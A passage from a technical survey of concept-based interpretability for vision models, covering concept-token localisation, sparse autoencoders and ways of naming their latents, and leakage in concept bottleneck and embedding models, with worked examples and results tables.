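ViConEx-Med returns to one learned query token per concept. The early layers of its transformer process only the image patches, and the concept tokens attend to those patches in the last layers. Averaging a token's entries gives the concept's score, which is compared with its yes-or-no label during training. Another loss penalises similarity between the tokens, to push them towards different parts of the image. Assuming that concepts appear in different places is reasonable for areas of colour on a skin lesion, but doubtful for "beak" and "curved beak", which belong in the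 same place.

The full model adds a second token for each concept, made from text. ChatGPT wrote clinical descriptions of the concepts, and a medical image-and-text model encoded the descriptions as vectors. These text tokens attend to the patches in the middle layers. The model computes a third score directly from the patch tokens and averages all three.

To produce the final map, the method adds the visual and text tokens' maps, multiplies the sum by a map computed from the patch tokens, and spreads the result between patches that attend to each other. Good localisation is therefore evidence for this combination of steps, not for the concept tokens alone.

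Patrício and colleagues compared the model with five earlier methods on six datasets. The closest competitor was usually MCTformer+, which also uses several learned tokens. They measured localisation with the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the map and the mask, divided by the sum of their areas. Each cell below gives concept accuracy and then Dice, both in per cent.

| Dataset (test images) | Concepts | MCTformer+ | ViConEx-Med, visual tokens only | ViConEx-Med, full |
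|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 (200) | six skin colours | 86.0 / 69.8 | 86.3 / 72.2 | 85.2 / 72.5 |
| Derm7pt (320) | six skin colours | 86.2 / 76.0 | 86.1 / 75.9 | 85.3 / 78.6 |
| PH² (21) | six skin colours | 84.7 / 70.6 | 88.4 / 75.0 | 84.9 / 77.2 |
| SynSkin (1,003) | six skin colours | 99.8 / 57.8 | 99.8 / 63.6 | 99.7 / 65.1 |
| ISIC 2018 (1,000) | five skin structures | 87.9 / 78.0 | 88.1 / 79.9 | 88.2 / 79.5 |
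| DDR (225) | four retinal lesions | 67.6 / 33.9 | 72.6 / 37.6 | 70.3 / 40.2 |

The other four baselines were CCBE, MICA, CLAT and ExpLICD. Only CLAT beat the full model's Dice score on any dataset, with 73.1% on HAM10000. Adding the text tokens improved localisation but reduced accuracy on every dataset except ISIC 2018, where it did neither. The PH² results come from just 21 test images, so they are weak evidence.

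The SynSkin row is the most informative. Patrício and colleagues generated its images by painting colours into known regions, so the masks contain no annotation errors. The full model recognised the colours almost perfectly, but its Dice score was 65.1%, which corresponds to an intersection over union of about 0.48. MCTformer+, CLAT and ExpLICD were also more than 99% accurate, with Dice scores between 55% and 61%.

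A likely reason is that a presence label doesn't require a model to find the whole region. One clearly red patch is enough to conclude that a lesion contains red. The coarse patch grid may also blur the edges, but it can't explain a map whose peak is in the wrong place. Averaged over all datasets, the highest point of the full model's map fell inside the correct region 53% of the time, compared with 32% for MCTformer+. That test included only concepts the model had predicted correctly.

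### What labels for the map add

Supervising the map penalises a model for missing part of a region, which presence labels don't do. On CUB, the Concept Transformer's module reached 88.0% accuracy with its concept loss and 76.9% without it. Hong and colleagues found almost the same gap when they ran it themselves, 86.4% against 75.4%. It is hard to tell from these results how much supervising location helps, because the loss covers both the presence and the location of concepts, and switching it off removes both.

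The benefit for classification is also smaller than the gap suggests. In a single-run comparison by Sinha and colleagues, adding the supervised module to an ordinary ViT-Base with no concept information raised accuracy on CUB from 82.9% to 84.4%. Much of the 11-point gap may therefore come from the module working badly without supervision. None of these papers compares maps from the same model trained once with presence labels alone and once with masks as well, which would be a cleaner test.

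### Concepts without a region

Some concepts describe the whole object. For example, no group of patches contains the shape of a perching bird in the way that some patches contain its beak. On CUB, the Concept Transformer handles such concepts with a second module that reads only the CLS token, and then averages the two modules' class scores. Because the second module reads a single token, it produces one weight per concept and no spatial map. ASCENT-ViT also keeps a separate attention matrix for these concepts, and its loss compares only the matrix for spatial concepts with the annotated locations.

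Labels can still train the weights of such concepts. On Pascal aPY, where every attribute describes the whole object, Rigotti and colleagues raised λ from 0 to 5. The mean squared error of the concept weights fell from 0.246 to 0.060, while classification accuracy was 61.2% at both settings. As with the slots, accuracy wasn't a way to tell whether the model had learned the concepts.

The split also affects editing in ASCENT-ViT. At test time, users can correct the concepts without a region but not the ones they can see on a map.

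ViConEx-Med has no separate route for concepts that a mask cannot outline, such as asymmetry. The paper cites the ABCDE rule that doctors use to assess moles, which begins with asymmetry, but tests the model on colours and on structures that a mask can outline. A token for asymmetry would still produce a map, because its attention weights must sum to one.

Without a region to compare, we can only check whether the model chose the right concept. Hong and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, using its 100 categories as concepts and 20 broader groups as classes. The Concept Transformer chose the right group for 92.1% of images but the right concept for only 73.3%. For example, it correctly classified a picture of a boy as "people" but gave the most weight to the concept "baby". Their slot-based model chose the right concept for 83.4% of images.

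## How do sparse dictionaries find concepts, and how are these named?

Supervised tokens can represent only the concepts on their list, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no list and can also find concepts that nobody thought of. But the SAE's directions are named only after it has learned them, and a name can be wrong even when the direction is useful.

### One activation, step by step

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a longer list of latent values, and a decoder, which rebuilds x from them. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, give the equations for TopK, now a standard version:

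a = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

z = TopK(a)

x̂ = W_d z + b_d

W_e and W_d are learned weights, and b_e and b_d are learned offsets. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and TopK sets all but the k largest values to zero. Each column of W_d is one latent's direction, scaled to length 1. Training mainly reduces the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖².

For example, suppose the activation is x = (1, 2) and the dictionary has four directions, (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). For simplicity, the offsets are zero and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder. Each latent's raw value is the dot product of x with its direction, which gives 1, 2, 2.2 and −0.4. ReLU sets the last value to 0. With k = 1, only the third latent is kept, and the decoder returns 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.32, 1.76). The squared error is 0.32² + 0.24² = 0.16.

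If the third latent responds to stripes, the SAE describes this activation as "2.2 units of stripes". But the loss only favours short descriptions that rebuild the activation well, whether or not they are meaningful.

Keeping two latents would raise this toy SAE's error to 3.2, because the second and third directions overlap and the decoder would count their shared part twice. A trained encoder avoids this by learning weights that suit its own k. Jacquier and colleagues note that a TopK SAE reconstructs less well if k changes after training, perhaps partly because the encoder's weights no longer suit the new k.

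In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) treat SAEs and older methods as searches for codes Z and a dictionary D that minimise ‖A − ZDᵀ‖², where A holds the activations. The methods differ in their constraints. K-means clustering allows each activation only one dictionary entry, principal component analysis (PCA) requires the entries to be at right angles, and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) forbids negative numbers. An SAE computes the codes with a small network and limits how many entries are active. Because it trains in batches, it can handle hundreds of millions of tokens. On four large vision models, SAEs reconstructed the activations more accurately than the classical methods at the same sparsity.

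### Enforcing sparsity

The original SAE adds an L1 penalty, λΣ|z|, to the loss. In the example, λ = 0.4 would lower the best value for the third latent from 2.2 to 2.0, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the increase in reconstruction error. This shrinkage affects every active latent, so the SAE systematically underestimates how strongly a concept is present. The penalty also produces dead latents, which never become active again.

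TopK avoids shrinkage because it leaves the values it keeps unchanged. However, someone has to choose k, and every activation gets the same number of latents, whether it comes from a crowded street or a patch of sky. BatchTopK instead keeps the k × B largest values across a batch of B activations, so an activation from the street can use more latents than one from the sky.

JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged and the rest become zero. Training penalises the number of active latents, not their size, so it doesn't push their values towards zero. This number changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and the method smooths the jumps when it calculates gradients.

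A Matryoshka SAE, named after nesting dolls, changes what the latents have to do together. It arranges them in order and sums the reconstruction error over several nested groups:

L = Σⱼ ‖x − x̂(first lⱼ latents)‖²

The smallest group has to rebuild the whole activation on its own, which favours general concepts, and later latents add detail. *CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) combines this loss with BatchTopK. Its SAE reconstructs activations from CLIP, a pair of image and text encoders trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. The SAE has 8,192 latents in six groups, the first with about 66.

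The number of active latents strongly affects how much variance an SAE explains and how many of its latents are dead. When Wittenmayer and colleagues trained on ImageNet with an average of 6 active latents per patch, the SAE left 19% of the variance unexplained, compared with 15% for 12 active latents and 4% for 128. The SAE with 6 active latents also had 1,266 dead ones, while the SAE with 12 had only 6 dead. The sparsity rule made less difference to the finished classifier, whose ImageNet accuracy changed by less than two percentage points when L1, TopK or BatchTopK replaced the Matryoshka design.

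### Whole images or patches

An SAE can take as input either one vector for the whole image, such as CLIP's final image vector, or each patch token separately. With one vector, a latent's value indicates whether the concept is somewhere in the image. With patch tokens, the latent has a value at every patch, and these values can be laid out as a map. Patch tokens also provide far more training data. CFM's version of CLIP cuts each image into 196 patches, so about 12 million images supply roughly two billion activations.

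The choice between whole-image and patch vectors also affects which concepts the SAE can tell apart. If cows nearly always stand in fields, whole-image vectors contain few examples of one without the other. Patch vectors separate the two better because one patch shows the cow's flank and another shows grass.

CLIP's patch vectors are noisy, so CFM smooths them before passing them to the SAE. It averages each patch's vector with those of patches that DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, would represent similarly. A small convolutional layer, trained on 1,000 images, predicts DINO's similarities, so DINO doesn't have to run on new images. In Wittenmayer and colleagues' tests, segmentation was much worse without smoothing. But smoothing also means that the dictionary describes vectors the original CLIP never computes, and that a latent's value at one patch partly reflects other patches.

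### Splitting, absorption and merging

Sparsity can favour a latent that combines two concepts over a separate latent for each. Suppose one direction, (1, 0), stands for "bird", and another, (0, 1), for whatever distinguishes a robin from other birds. A robin then produces the activation (1, 1). An SAE could represent it with two latents, each with a value of 1, giving an L1 penalty of 2λ. But a single "robin" latent with the direction (0.71, 0.71) and a value of 1.41 reconstructs it equally well with a penalty of 1.41λ. Under TopK, which limits the number of active latents, using the single latent leaves room for one more.

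Training therefore favours putting the bird direction inside the "robin" latent and leaving the "bird" latent at zero for robins, which is called absorption. The pictures that activate the "bird" latent most strongly will still show birds, so its name looks right, but anyone who uses it to find birds will miss the robins.

Feature splitting is a related effect of dictionary size. With more latents available, a general "bird" latent can split into latents for robins, gulls and owls. This can be useful, since a biologist may want the finer categories. But it means the number of concepts an SAE finds depends partly on the dictionary size someone chose.

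For the same reason, an SAE may merge concepts that occur together. If every cow in the data stood in a field and every field had a cow, one "cow in a field" latent would be sparser than two separate ones. Reconstruction would be perfect, and further training on those pictures would not separate the concepts. Using patch tokens helps separate the cow from the field, but not properties that share a patch, such as the colour and texture of a lemon.

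Researchers first described splitting and absorption in language models, and there is less evidence for them in image models. The Matryoshka loss is one response to these problems. Its first group of latents is too small to include one for "robin", so the "bird" latent has to stay active on robins to keep the error down. This causes problems later, when a program tries to name the more specific latents.

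### Different runs, different dictionaries

The most awkward finding is that training the same SAE twice can produce different concepts. Fel and colleagues trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed and matched up the entries of the resulting dictionaries one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity. The average cosine similarity of the pairs is the stability score:

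Stability(D, D′) = max over pairings of (1/n) Σᵢ cos(Dᵢ, D′ at i's partner)

A score of 1 means that both runs found the same directions. For TopK SAEs trained on DINOv2, the score was about 0.5. In one example, the second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had no close match in another, where the nearest direction had a cosine similarity of 0.58. Changing 5% or 10% of the training data had a similar effect.

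Fel and colleagues suggest, as a first approximation, that half the concepts reappear in a new run and the other half are new. This doesn't follow from the average alone, which would also be 0.5 if every concept had a mediocre match. Either way, a list of "the concepts in DINOv2" from a single run partly depends on the random seed.

Their reply, the Archetypal SAE, restricts where the directions can lie. It builds the dictionary from real activations:

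D = WA, where every entry of W is at least 0 and every row of W adds up to 1

Each dictionary entry is therefore a weighted average of activations that the model produced. For example, weighting the activations (4, 0) and (0, 4) by 0.25 and 0.75 gives the entry (1, 3). An ordinary SAE can place its entries anywhere, including in directions where there are no data, and their placement differs between runs. The archetypal version allows less variation, and its stability was comparable to that of the classical methods. It works with any sparsity rule, including TopK and JumpReLU.

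Restricting dictionary entries to averages of real activations may prevent them from isolating some concepts, such as stripes if they only ever appear together with an animal or a fabric. A relaxed version lets entries move slightly away from the averages, and it matched ordinary SAEs in reconstruction while staying stable. A dictionary must be stable for others to check it, but stability doesn't show that its entries are meaningful, because a method could return the same uninterpretable directions every time and score 1 for stability.

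Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptualizing Embeddings*, question whether a dictionary needs more entries than the activation space has dimensions. Their method, CEDAR, rotates the activation, keeps the k coordinates furthest from zero, and rotates the result back. The rotation is reversible, so any error comes from dropping coordinates, and training looks for the rotation that minimises this error. With few active coordinates, CEDAR reconstructed the activations about as well as SAEs did, and participants in a user study preferred its concepts to those of a Matryoshka SAE.

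That challenges the idea that only a huge dictionary can untangle a model's concepts. But rotating a 512-number vector gives only 512 axes, far fewer than the concepts people can name in photographs. The values can also be negative, so an axis named "wooden" might be active because the image is strongly the opposite of wooden, and the name doesn't describe that opposite.

### The nearest word

CLIP makes automatic naming possible because its text vectors live in the same space as its image vectors. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, trained an SAE with an L1 penalty on CLIP's image vectors, using a collection of about three million pictures. They then encoded the 20,000 most frequent English words with CLIP's text encoder and gave each latent the word whose vector was closest to its direction:

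name of latent c = the word v with the highest cos(p_c, T(v))

where p_c is the latent's direction and T(v) is the text vector. If only this latent were active, the decoder would return p_c times a positive number, apart from any offset, so the method in effect asks which caption word CLIP would match to an image containing nothing else.

Naming latents this way often works. Rao and colleagues show latents named "turquoise", "striped", "fog" and "sunglasses" whose most activating pictures fit the word in four different datasets. The latent named "asleep" responds to sleeping animals of several species. These are selected examples with high similarity between the latent's direction and the word. When people rated latents with high, medium and low similarity, they found the pictures less consistent and the names less accurate as similarity fell. Low similarity is therefore a useful warning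 that a name may be wrong, but users can't see it if a tool prints only the name.

The formula returns a word for every latent, even if the right one is missing from the list. A latent for the pattern of light on the bottom of a swimming pool has no common one-word name, so it might become "pool" or "ripple". Near-synonyms cause errors that are harder to notice. "Puppy" may be slightly closer than "dog" to a latent that responds to all dogs, and a reader will then wrongly conclude that the latent does not respond to adult dogs.

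In one odd example from Kubaty and colleagues, a Matryoshka SAE produced the concepts "marley" and "petrol" for a photograph of a dog. "Marley" may not be pure noise, since captions can include a dog's name, but it describes little of the picture.

A name can also fit a latent's strongest responses but not its weaker ones. People usually check a latent by looking at its five or ten most activating images, a tiny and favourable sample. Jacquier and colleagues provide some evidence of this bias in an SAE on a large vision transformer. For each latent, they found the ImageNet category that activated it most often. With k = 64, this category made up an average of 13% of the images that activated the latent, or 31% when the images were weighted by how strongly they activated it. A low share isn't itself a fault, since a latent for "striped" should respond to many categories, but the gap between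 the two figures means that weak responses are more mixed than strong ones.

One of their remedies penalises the values that TopK discards. An ordinary TopK SAE never learns to keep these values low because they don't affect the reconstruction. The penalty raised the two shares to 17% and 37% without making the reconstruction worse.

### Starting with the vocabulary

*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) avoids naming directions by choosing the words first. Its dictionary consists of CLIP's text vectors for a fixed vocabulary, so every entry has a name from the start. For each image, as *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) sets out, it solves

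ĉ = argmin ‖a − Dc‖² + λ‖c‖₁

where a is CLIP's image vector, the columns of D are the text vectors, and c says how much of each word to use. There is no SAE to train, so the dictionary can't change between runs. If the method describes a picture as "dog, grass, frisbee", those words together come close to rebuilding its vector.

But the vocabulary limits what SpLiCE can find. An SAE may have a latent for the light in the swimming pool, even if its name is poor, while SpLiCE can only approximate that concept with words it already has or leave it in the reconstruction error. The vectors for near-synonyms such as "dog", "puppy" and "hound" also point in similar directions, and the L1 penalty tends to leave only one of them with a nonzero weight. A small change in the image could change which word that is, which would look like a change of concept.

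A word's text vector reflects how people write captions as well as what the thing looks like. A good fit shows that CLIP places the image near certain words, but not that CLIP has separate internal parts for them.

### Names that depend on other concepts

CFM again uses learned directions, but names them with the help of their neighbours because the nearest-word method fails on the specific latents of a Matryoshka SAE. For example, one of these latents responds to baked potatoes. An earlier latent already supplies the general potato direction, so the later one stores only the remainder, and the word closest to that remainder was "Inspiron", a brand of laptop.

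The remedy is to find each latent's parents and add them back. For latents i and j, Wittenmayer and colleagues calculate

C_ij = (total activation of j on patches where i is also active) / (total activation of j on all patches)

If "alloy wheels" has values of 4, 3 and 1 on three patches, and "motor car" is active on the first two, then those two patches hold 7/8, or 0.875, of the total activation of "alloy wheels". This is above the threshold of 0.75, so "motor car" becomes a parent of "alloy wheels". "Alloy wheels" doesn't become a parent of "motor car", because "motor car" is also active on many patches without wheels. To name a latent, CFM adds its direction to those of its parents, weighting each by how active it is, and uses the word nearest to the sum. For example, adding a latent's direction to that of its parent "potatoes" gives the name "baked potato".

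CFM also expands the vocabulary. It combines common words with phrases and terms from web captions, and removes many abstract words using concreteness ratings. It puts the words into templates for nouns, verbs and adjectives because CLIP's text encoder would otherwise favour nouns. When GPT-5-mini judged whether named concepts were present in photographs, CFM's names beat randomly chosen ones by 43 percentage points, compared with 20 for Discover-then-Name.

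The parent rule measures only whether latents are active on the same patches, so it can't distinguish a kind ("husky" under "dog") from a part ("wheel" under "car") or from something that often appears alongside the parent. Wittenmayer and colleagues inspected the resulting hierarchies and chose the lowest threshold that avoided spurious links. A wrong parent makes the diagram misleading, and its direction is also used to name every child.

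They acknowledge that some naming errors remain. Some names are close but wrong, such as "accessory fruit". Others result from coincidences in the data, or from shapes and textures that have no name of their own and are given the name of a similar-looking object, as with one latent named "pigs knuckles". Under "sun lounger", several latents have sensible regions and relationships but names that are far too general. A larger vocabulary can help only if the language has a word for the concept and CLIP associates that word with the right images.

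### Fixing the names and learning the directions

In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) try to explain classifiers that have no text encoder. Their method, Language-Anchored Decomposition, is a form of NMF, not an SAE, but it solves the same kind of problem. For each class, GPT-4o-mini generates 25 short concepts, such as "pointy ears" and "whiskers" for a cat. To locate them, the method draws a small red circle on the image at each point of a grid and uses CLIP to measure how similar the marked image is to a prompt for each concept, such as "a photo of whiskers". These similarities form a matrix S, with a row for each location and a column for each concept.

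Ordinary NMF would learn both the concept values and the directions. Here S stays fixed, and the method learns only the directions W that best rebuild the classifier's activations:

minimise ½‖A − SWᵀ‖², with no negative entries in W

Suppose there are two locations and two concepts. "Ears" scores 0.3 at the first location and 0.1 at the second, while "whiskers" scores 0.1 and 0.3. If one channel of the classifier has values 7 and 5 at these locations, the weights must satisfy 0.3w₁ + 0.1w₂ = 7 and 0.1w₁ + 0.3w₂ = 5. The solution is w₁ = 20 for ears and w₂ = 10 for whiskers. Repeating this for every channel gives each name a direction in the classifier's space. For a new image, the method keeps the weights W fixed and calculates new concept values from the classifier's activations, without CLIP.

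Akash and colleagues tested this on 500 ImageNet classes with ResNet-34, a convolutional network. Insertion scores are high if adding back the most important concepts restores the prediction, and deletion scores are high if removing them destroys it. The method scored 0.973 on insertion and 0.902 on deletion. FACE, the strongest method that doesn't name its concepts, scored 0.952 and 0.939, so attaching names lowered the deletion score slightly. When the method also learned the concept values, its deletion score fell to 0.507.

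They conclude that language steers the method towards directions that matter to the classifier. But in their comparison, the values both become free and lose their connection to words. Fixing S to the maps of unrelated words, or shuffling the names between maps, would separate the effects of these two changes, but they report neither test. Deletion also can't show that a name is right, because if the "whiskers" direction really captures the whole face, removing it will damage the prediction just as much.

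On photographs of skin lesions, the concept names were plausible for the disease but didn't describe the marked regions. The concepts mostly marked the lesion's edge and the surrounding skin rather than the texture that dermatologists examine. For one type of lesion, the concept named "fluid filled" marked the rim. Deletion was only 0.418, though still higher than for the other methods. The maps were even more diffuse on a vision transformer.

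The explanation can only include concepts that the language model generates. If a classifier recognises a class by a photographer's watermark, the 25 generated concepts will probably not include the watermark, and the method will attribute its effect to other concepts or leave it out.

### Concepts that are not single directions

All of these methods name single directions, but some concepts may not correspond to a single direction. Hue, for instance, runs in a circle from red through yellow, green and blue back to red. If a model stored hue that way, it would need at least two dimensions, and no single direction would represent hue. An SAE could still cover the circle with several latents, each active on one arc. A program might name these "red", "orange" and so on, and the reader would see separate concepts with no sign that they form a circle.

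Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalars*, therefore define a concept as a manifold, a possibly curved surface within the space of activations. They compress the activations to fewer dimensions, look for dense clusters, and score each activation by how near it is to each cluster. In their tests on four vision transformers, this method measured the similarity between two models' representations better than methods based on linear concepts. They also cite work on language models that found features with more than one dimension.

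This evidence supports curved concepts only indirectly. A better measure of similarity between models doesn't necessarily explain either model better. The compression step also doesn't fully preserve how densely the points lie, and the researchers tuned its settings to produce well-separated clusters, so some of the structure may come from the method. The smooth clouds of tokens that *Into the Rabbit Hull* found in DINOv2 are more direct evidence against a few independent directions, but they too are compatible with several shapes.

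An SAE can reconstruct a curved concept accurately by covering it with many short, straight pieces, so a low reconstruction error can't settle whether the concept is straight or curved. Apparent feature splitting might then be a correct description of a concept that varies continuously, and the mistake would be giving each piece a separate name. Clusters are also hard to name, because a curved surface has no single direction to compare with a text vector, as an individual latent does.

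## Do concept bottleneck models predict through the concepts they name?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) starts with named concepts, whereas the features in a sparse dictionary are named after they are learned. One part of the CBM predicts the concepts from the image, and another predicts the class from the concept scores. If the model classifies a photograph as a crow, the scores, such as 0.97 for "black wings", should explain why. In practice, the scores can contain information beyond the concepts they name, and some designs give the class predictor additional inputs.

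Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned ordinary networks into CBMs by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept. Let g be the part that turns an image x into concept scores, and f the part that turns those scores into a class. They compared three ways of training them:

- Independent training: g learns to predict the concept labels c from images, while f learns to predict the class y from the true labels c. At test time, f receives g(x) instead.
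- Sequential training: g learns first, in the same way, and f then learns from g's predictions.
- Joint training: both parts learn at once, by minimising a combined loss.

The joint loss is

L = L_class(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_concept(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

where λ sets how much errors about concepts count. Koh and colleagues reduced CUB's 312 attributes to 112 and used them to predict the 200 species. The independent and sequential models classified about 76% of the test photographs correctly, the joint model 80% and an ordinary network 82.5%. All three CBMs matched about 97% of the concept labels. On knee X-rays, where the concepts were ten clinical signs such as bone spurs, the CBMs graded arthritis at least as accurately as the ordinary network.

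*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes a drawback of independent training, a mismatch between training and testing. The class predictor f is trained only on zeros and ones, but at test time it receives scores such as 0.6. Sequential and joint training avoid this by training f on the kind of scores it will receive, but f can then also learn to use anything else those scores encode.

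### Leakage through the scores

Leakage is information in a concept's score or vector beyond the concept it is named after. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of an animal classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the true concept labels can't separate them. Suppose the model gives cats 0.95 for fur and 0.90 for tail, and gives dogs the reverse. All four scores correctly indicate that the concept is present, yet f can separate the animals by which score is larger.

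Joint training encourages models to encode the class in small changes to concept scores. With the usual logarithmic losses, lowering one score from 0.95 to 0.90 adds about 0.05 to the concept loss, while telling cats from dogs instead of guessing can remove up to 0.69 from the class loss. The change lowers the total loss even if λ, the weight on the concept loss, is 1. Koh and colleagues used λ = 0.01 for their joint model on CUB.

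In sequential training, class prediction errors never influence g, so "Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models" presents this method as a way to reduce leakage. Sequential training removes the incentive for leakage, but leakage can still occur. For example, Mahinpei and colleagues told odd digits from even ones using two digit scores from a frozen network that had never learned that task.

Havasi and colleagues prefer hard CBMs, which pass only zeros and ones to the class predictor. The cat and the dog would then both become (1, 1), removing the hidden signal. But hard CBMs tend to be less accurate, for two reasons. First, the concept list may not contain enough information to determine the class. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out that CBMs implicitly assume it does. Second, hard CBMs usually predict each concept separately, so they can't learn that fur and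 scales exclude each other.

Havasi and colleagues add a side channel to make up for the missing information. It is a small set of unnamed yes-or-no concepts that the model learns from the data. The model also predicts concepts one after another, using the earlier predictions for each new one, to capture the connections between them. With both changes, hard CBMs became competitive with soft ones, which pass on the exact scores. Users can average out the side channel if they need a decision that rests on the named concepts alone.

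### The vectors behind a CEM's scores

A concept embedding model (CEM) instead gives the class predictor a whole vector for each concept. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, introduced the design to keep accuracy high when concept labels are scarce. For each concept i, the model computes two vectors from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to the concept score pᵢ:

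ĉᵢ = pᵢ cᵢ⁺(x) + (1 − pᵢ) cᵢ⁻(x)

For example, with a score of 0.9 for "red wings", a "present" vector of (2, 1) and an "absent" vector of (0, −1), the mixture is (1.8, 0.8). Another species with red wings might have the same score and the same "absent" vector but a "present" vector of (2, 3), which gives (1.8, 2.6). A user sees the same score both times, but the class predictor receives different vectors and can use the difference to separate the species.

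Training on concept labels doesn't prevent this. The score is a weighted sum of all the numbers in both vectors, passed through a sigmoid. If each vector has 16 numbers, fixing the score puts only one constraint on the 32 numbers, so they can still vary with the image. Setting the score to exactly 1 doesn't help either, because the class predictor then receives cᵢ⁺(x), which still depends on the image. With CUB's 112 concepts, the class predictor receives 1,792 numbers, while the user sees only the 112 scores.

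Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues deliberately gave the vectors extra capacity to capture meaning beyond the labels. During training, they also randomly replaced some predicted scores with the true labels, which teaches the class predictor to respond to corrections but leaves the two vectors free to carry other information.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that CEMs may therefore be less interpretable than plain CBMs. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found that the average CEM concept leaked almost twice as much information about the class as the average CBM concept, though this result comes from one training run per model on a synthetic benchmark.

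### What CUB's labels can support

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) carried out the most detailed check of these models on real photographs. They first compared CUB's instance-level labels with the class-level labels that Koh and colleagues made by majority vote, and found that the two agree on only about 82% of image–concept pairs.

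Some of the disagreements arise because the attribute is typical of the species but hidden in the photograph, as with the legs of a swimming bird. But in nearly two-thirds of them, the annotator marked an attribute as present when it is absent according to the majority vote. This can happen when males and females have different plumage. Annotators also make mistakes, such as describing a tail when only the head is visible.

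A model can match class-level labels perfectly just by recognising the species. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that scores well above 82% are possible only with the help of cues to the species. If so, Koh and colleagues' 97% concept accuracy partly reflects species recognition.

That is slightly overstated, because only one person labelled each photograph. Where that person made a mistake and the majority vote is right, a model that detects the attribute correctly will agree with the vote. Keeping only the labels that annotators were most certain about raised agreement to just 84%, so hesitant answers aren't the main cause of the disagreement. Confident annotators can still be wrong, though.

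The audit then tested how well the concepts alone identify a species by training three kinds of classifier on the true instance-level labels, without images. The best one identified 37.5% of the test birds, compared with 0.5% for guessing. Class-level labels would be useless for this test because each species has a unique list, so a lookup table would identify every bird correctly.

Widely used CBMs and CEMs exceed 70% accuracy on CUB, about twice the 37.5% that the concept labels support. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as any accuracy beyond what the best possible predictor could achieve from the true concepts, apart from what a deliberate side channel adds. The 37.5% figure only approximates this limit, because the labels contain errors and yes-or-no answers discard detail. For example, a model may see exactly how curved a beak is, which is legitimate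 evidence about the beak. The paper therefore treats 37.5% as the centre of a rough reference band.

### Probing the scores and the vectors

To find out whether the models' predictions bypass the scores, Saralajew and colleagues froze a jointly trained CBM and a CEM and fitted linear probes to predict the species. One probe used the 112 exact scores, another used the same scores rounded to present or absent, and a third, for the CEM only, used its concept vectors. If the CEM's predictions depended only on its scores, the probe on the scores should be about as accurate as the CEM. All figures are percentages of test photographs classified correctly, averaged over three training runs.

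| Training labels | Model | Model's own prediction | Probe on exact scores | Probe on rounded scores | Probe on vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-level | CEM | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 | 75.0 |
| Class-level | CBM | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 | – |
| Instance-level | CEM | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 | 68.6 |
| Instance-level | CBM | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 | – |

The CEM is more accurate than its scores alone support, by 7.2 percentage points with class-level labels and 15.3 points with instance-level labels. The probe on the vectors closes about three-quarters of the first gap and slightly more than all of the second. Most of the information missing from the scores is therefore in the vectors, and linear probes are probably not too weak to find it.

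The CBM also has gaps, of 3.6 and 1.0 points, even though it can predict only through the scores. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that part of the gap may arise because the CBM's class predictor was trained together with the rest of the network, while the probe was trained afterwards on frozen scores. Gaps of a few points are therefore weak evidence of a bypass, and the 15-point gap is stronger evidence than the 7-point one.

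Rounding the scores shows how much information their exact values carry, as in the example of cats and dogs. With instance-level labels, rounding lowers the accuracy of species predictions from the CEM's scores by 13.5 points, to near the 37.5% that the true labels support. With class-level labels, it lowers accuracy by less than one point for either model, because even the rounded scores of a typical photograph are close to the attribute list of one species. Choosing the species whose list was nearest to the CEM's rounded scores gave the right answer 70.5% of the time. So hard concepts, the remedy that Havasi and colleagues recommend, offer little protection when the labels themselves encode the species.

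### How species information gets into the scores

Even without a bypass, then, the scores of models trained on class-level labels support nearly 70% accuracy. To find out why, Saralajew and colleagues built a simpler model whose design they could vary. It compares a vector at each place in the image with a learned vector for the concept and keeps the best match:

sᵢ = max over places of cos(zᵢ, pᵢ)

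where zᵢ is the image's vector for concept i at that place and pᵢ is the concept's own vector. A linear probe on the frozen scores then measures how much information about the species they contain. The probe is the only route from the image to a species, so nothing can bypass the scores.

The main test limited the receptive field. In an ordinary ResNet-50, a unit in the last layers can respond to most of the image, so a score for "yellow belly" can depend on the head or the background. The test used BagNets, which are similar convolutional networks whose units respond only to a small square of the image, in this case 33, 17 or 9 pixels wide. All the models below used class-level labels and a separate set of weights for each concept.

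| Network | Training | Concept accuracy (%) | Species accuracy from scores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Concepts only | 95.8 | 72.1 |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | Concepts only | 90.4 | 42.8 |
| BagNet, 17 pixels | Concepts only | 84.0 | 32.0 |
| BagNet, 9 pixels | Concepts only | 76.2 | 15.9 |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | Concepts and species jointly | 70.6 | 55.0 |

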